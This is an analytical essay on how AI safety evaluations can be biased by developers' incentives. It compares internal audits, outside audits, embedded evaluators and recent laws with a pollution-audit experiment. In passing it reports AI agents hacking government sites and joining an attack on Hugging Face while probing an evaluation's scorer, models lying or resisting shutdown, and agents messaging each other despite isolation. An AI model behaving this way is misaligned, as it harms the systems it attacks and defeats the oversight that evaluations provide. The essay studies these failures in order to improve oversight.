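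Outsiders have also confirmed dangerous behaviour, so the evidence for it does not come only from AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI acknowledged its part, and the evaluation organisation Transluce revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked US and Australian government websites.

Test scores are harder to confirm. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing AI safety. A government's score could differ from a developer's because the two tested under different conditions, so a gap would not prove that the developer had inflated its score.

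### A false result, an exaggerated meaning or a true result used for publicity

Critics of the developers often combine accusations that need different evidence. The most serious accusation is that the test results are too high. Marcus, Serazio and Sacks do not identify any inflated figure. The number of flaws that Mythos found could be inflated, since much of it was unvalidated, but nobody has shown that it was wrong. Elicitation errors also usually lower scores.

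There is more evidence that people exaggerate what a correct result means. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling an audience at Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". A test can show that a model lied or resisted being switched off, but not that it wanted to live. Harari doesn't work for a developer, but when someone like him repeats such a story, the developer gets the publicity without making the claim itself.

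*The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, in The Indian Express, similarly objects to describing the Hugging Face attack with words such as "agents" and "messages", which it says make software sound human and so exaggerate its abilities. The words may mislead some readers, but plainer ones would not change what happened. A security team would have to defend against such an attack whether or not the software had anything like a human mind.

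The best-supported accusation is that developers publicise true results for gain. Anthropic promoted its Mythos warning with a slick video, and the Associated Press reports that the companies used Coxon's resignation to draw attention to their own safety work as they sought money from investors. Such publicity can distort the public's view of which risks matter without overstating any of them, because a developer could describe one danger accurately and at length while saying very little about another. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the talk of human extinction takes attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war.

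### One model, two audiences

A developer can overstate a model's power to investors and understate its danger to regulators, because the two groups reward different answers. It can do this with accurate numbers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into each practice network on a single attempt. With ten independent attempts at each, it breaks into about 89% of the networks. The sales team tells investors 89%, and the safety team tells the regulator 20%.

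Both figures are accurate, but at least one audience will get the wrong impression unless it also learns the number of attempts. The higher figure is more useful to the regulator if an attacker can keep trying without being noticed, and the lower one if the first failure sets off an alarm.

The developer could also give investors and the regulator the same test result but describe the safeguards differently. It might tell investors that paying customers will be able to use the model's full hacking skills for security work, and tell the regulator that safeguards block those skills. Both statements could be true if only vetted customers get full access. But if the developer tells investors that almost anyone can pass the vetting, the regulator has a misleading picture of the risk.

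An investigator would need the complete test logs to detect this, including runs the developer never published. For every run, the logs should give the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The investigator could then trace each figure in investor presentations and reports to regulators back to the runs behind it. A stock market prospectus is especially useful because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one.

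One discrepancy could be innocent, since the sales and safety teams may have chosen their methods separately. It would be much more suspicious if the investors' figure came from the more generous method for model after model, or if staff chose the methods after seeing the results. Drafts and internal messages could show whether anyone had compared the two figures and decided which one each audience should see.

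## Which safeguards for AI evaluation the evidence supports

Anyone comparing what a developer told investors with what it told regulators would need its complete test logs, which outsiders rarely get. Most proposals for improving AI evaluation would open such records to someone who gains nothing from a launch, such as an internal auditor, an outside firm or an evaluator who works inside the company. Nobody has run an experiment like the Gujarat audit experiment on AI developers, so the best evidence on each proposal is how similar arrangements worked elsewhere.

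### Internal audit

Internal auditors report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could set up such a team.

The team could audit the models, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves. It could audit the systems around them, such as the monitoring meant to detect misuse. Or it could audit decisions, including whether managers released a model without the required approval. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to give the most direct evidence of danger, but also to cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decisions are cheaper and stay valid longer, but a company can have good procedures on paper and still be unsafe. The credit-reporting company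 Equifax had risk registers and written incident plans, yet it left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

Audits also have to keep up with new releases. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between yearly audits. A quicker review with a narrower scope takes six to eight weeks.

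The developer could employ the whole audit team, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues think a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists gives the most flexibility. The head of audit could keep the most sensitive material inside the company and let the specialists work from answers to detailed questions. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models largely in this way. This protects secrets, but the outside reviewer has to rely on the developer's account for many of the facts.

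Reporting to the board is standard for internal auditors in other industries, but it hasn't protected them from pressure. More than half of the North American heads of internal audit in Miller and Rittenberg's survey said someone had told them to omit or change an important finding. At JPMorgan Chase, the group that reviewed Hagan's risk model was outside the trading office but still approved the model before anyone had fixed its problems.

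Gomez and colleagues also want to insulate in-house auditors from incentives tied to developing or releasing models. The incentive model supports this, and there is weaker support from the finding that insurers under-reserved more often when their actuaries were also company officers. But in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, even agents paid a flat fee were biased towards their clients.

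Removing an auditor's bonus may not remove the financial motive. An auditor with $2 million of the company's shares loses $100,000 if a bad finding lowers the share price by 5%. An auditor who hopes to move to a product team also has a reason to please that team, whoever the auditor reports to. A developer that wanted to separate its evaluators from product success would have to deal with shares and promotion as well as bonuses, and would still need an outside check for the remaining bias.

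### Outside audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They describe four levels of audit. The first takes a few weeks and could cost $300,000 to $600,000. It would find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but could miss those that appear only with skilled elicitation and anything the developer deliberately hid. The second takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Its auditors would rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and could detect a developer that reported only its most favourable results.

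The third and fourth levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, such as a hidden training run. They would involve continuous monitoring and could cost several million dollars a year, but they are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of advanced models and, soon, the second level for the leading ones. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even a large error would hardly matter to the biggest companies, since a $1 million audit would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue 0.005% of that revenue.

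At the second level, auditors might backcheck the developer's own tests by repeating them. Backchecks suit AI models better than factories, whose emissions change from week to week, because a second team can test an identical saved copy of the model. The auditors would also confirm that customers were using the version tested, which was in doubt when Google updated Deep Think.

The proposal differs from the Gujarat experiment in several respects:

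| | Gujarat's new system | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Mostly left open, with standard contract terms to discourage shopping |
| Who pays | A central pool | Left open, but not the developer at the third level |
| How the fee is set | Flat, with an accuracy bonus in the second year | May not depend on the result |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineers repeated 20% of readings | An oversight body would inspect audits and could withdraw accreditation |

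A fee that doesn't depend on the result is the weakest of these protections. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may still think the next contract, or continued access to models, depends on a favourable report. They want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. The money could come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers or an industry levy. They don't recommend one, but say payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

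Some argue that insurers need accurate estimates of risk. This is true when an insurer decides which companies to cover, but a high estimate also helps it justify a high premium. Fazeli found signs of a similar problem in investor-paid credit ratings. A pool run by a regulator comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

The oversight body for AI auditors would resemble the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors check whether an auditor gathered enough evidence. It could go further by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests, as was done in a study of pollution audits in Gujarat. Even repeat testing might fail if developers still choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues, who ran the Gujarat study, expected it to fail there if plants kept choosing theirs.

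Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could all gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to look carefully at how much auditing the paper recommends, though it doesn't affect the comparison with Gujarat.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and talk to staff, while a tester without this access often sees only the finished version. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that has been preparing to do embedded work, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

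The investigations of that incident by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, suggest that access to a company's records matters a great deal. In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could detect a break-in from its own systems, but it could hardly have established what the agents were trying to do without OpenAI's records.

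METR examined one of OpenAI's models in June and called the company's monitoring reassuring. It was as independent and expert then as in August, so the additional records it had in August probably explain much of the difference between the two assessments. But by August METR also knew that something had gone wrong and where to look, and OpenAI had a reason to cooperate because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. An embedded evaluator would have to find the next problem without either advantage.

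Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Research on company auditors gives this argument only limited support, since most studies found no link between consulting fees and going-concern warnings. But those warnings are much easier to check than most judgements about AI.

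On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

The METR team has six members, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. A small team can still find serious problems, as METR did in August, but if it reports nothing about an area, that may only mean nobody had time to look there.

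OpenAI moved more slowly. It dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, that fear would weaken embedded evaluation, which depends on staff being willing to talk to evaluators.

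On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.

Some non-profit evaluators may fund their own work, but they still need the developer to keep giving them access. That need can influence them as a contract influences an auditor. Working closely with the developer could also make them more sympathetic to it, as may have happened to the rating analysts who dealt with the banks. Rotating evaluators might help a little, but Gujarat's old audit system rotated auditors and still produced false reports.

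Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could address part of this by agreeing in advance not to end an evaluator's access or block publication over an unwelcome finding.

### What the laws and the accord require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

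One of two laws California passed in September 2026 regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must join a public register from 2029. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in the same area at the developer within the past year. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so they can still hope for an offer afterwards.

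The other law, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, these organisations must have suitable expertise and remain independent of the companies they assess. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out.

European developers and others that sell in the EU can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the only one of these arrangements that lets a public body choose the evaluator against the developer's wishes,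 but it is a power to investigate rather than a routine check.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but CNBC notes that funding, access and reporting lines were still undecided.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can remove the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | No rule on dismissal |
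| California AB 1405 | No rule | No rule, but auditors may accept reasonable pay | The state can strike an auditor off the register |
| EU AI Act investigations | The European Commission | Not the evaluator's client, since the developer doesn't hire it | The Commission, which appoints the experts |
| White House accord | The developer | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Illinois therefore leaves the main source of pressure in place, because a developer that dislikes one year's report can apparently hire a different auditor for the next. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, but the coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice worse when readers can't check it.

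The Act already requires each large developer to pay a share of Illinois's administrative costs. The state could strengthen its system by collecting audit fees in the same way, assigning auditors at random and paying them from the pooled fees. It could draw the auditors from California's register once that exists.

An Illinois audit may also turn into box-ticking, where everyone completes the paperwork but misses the main dangers, as with the Nimrod's safety case. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mainly requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer with a lax framework could pass easily. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption would probably cover an evaluator who sincerely leans towards a low estimate.

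Lawmakers could rely less on test results by requiring some safeguards for every model above a certain size, much as regulators limit how far a bank's own models can lower the capital it must hold. Nobody would then gain from understating a danger to avoid these safeguards. As with banks, the drawback is that developers of safer models would bear unnecessary costs.

### Secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

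Publishing a full audit could help criminals or reveal trade secrets. Illinois lets developers remove such material from the public report if they describe what they removed and why. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so a developer could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a security matter. Letting an outsider compare the redacted and full versions could help prevent this. METR did so for an Anthropic document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

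Auditors also need a way to examine confidential information without leaking it. Brundage and colleagues suggest company-controlled laptops, on-site work at the developer's premises, and secure computing systems that protect both the model and the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure computing system of this kind, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

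The shortage of outside evaluators is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. Many other experts own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar these experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but would let them help if they disclosed their holdings.

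Even with so few organisations that the same teams would keep meeting the same developers, random assignment would remove the main reward for leniency, because a soft report wouldn't improve a team's chance of getting the next assignment. A small pool is a bigger problem for backchecks. If only two teams can test for biological risks and their staff trained together, they may share blind spots and confirm each other's mistakes.

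Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the developers they test, but they still face the other pressures. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its US counterpart has far less. Developers usually give outside evaluators access voluntarily, and can influence when the evaluators test and what they publish. A public evaluator with only two weeks before a launch may therefore underestimate a model's abilities. Governments can also weaken their own inspectors, as Kramer suspects happened at the PCAOB.

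There are too few large developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment by assigning half of them to a new system, but each developer runs many tests on each model, so a regulator could randomise the tests instead. If five developers each submitted 40 tests, the regulator could toss a coin for each test to decide whether the developer chooses the auditor or the regulator assigns one and pays a flat fee. A separate team would then repeat 20% of the tests in each group without knowing who ran them first. The 200 tests would not be fully independent, since many would involve the same model, and auditors might behave better because they knew about the experiment. The experiment could still show whether auditors report less danger when the developer chooses them.
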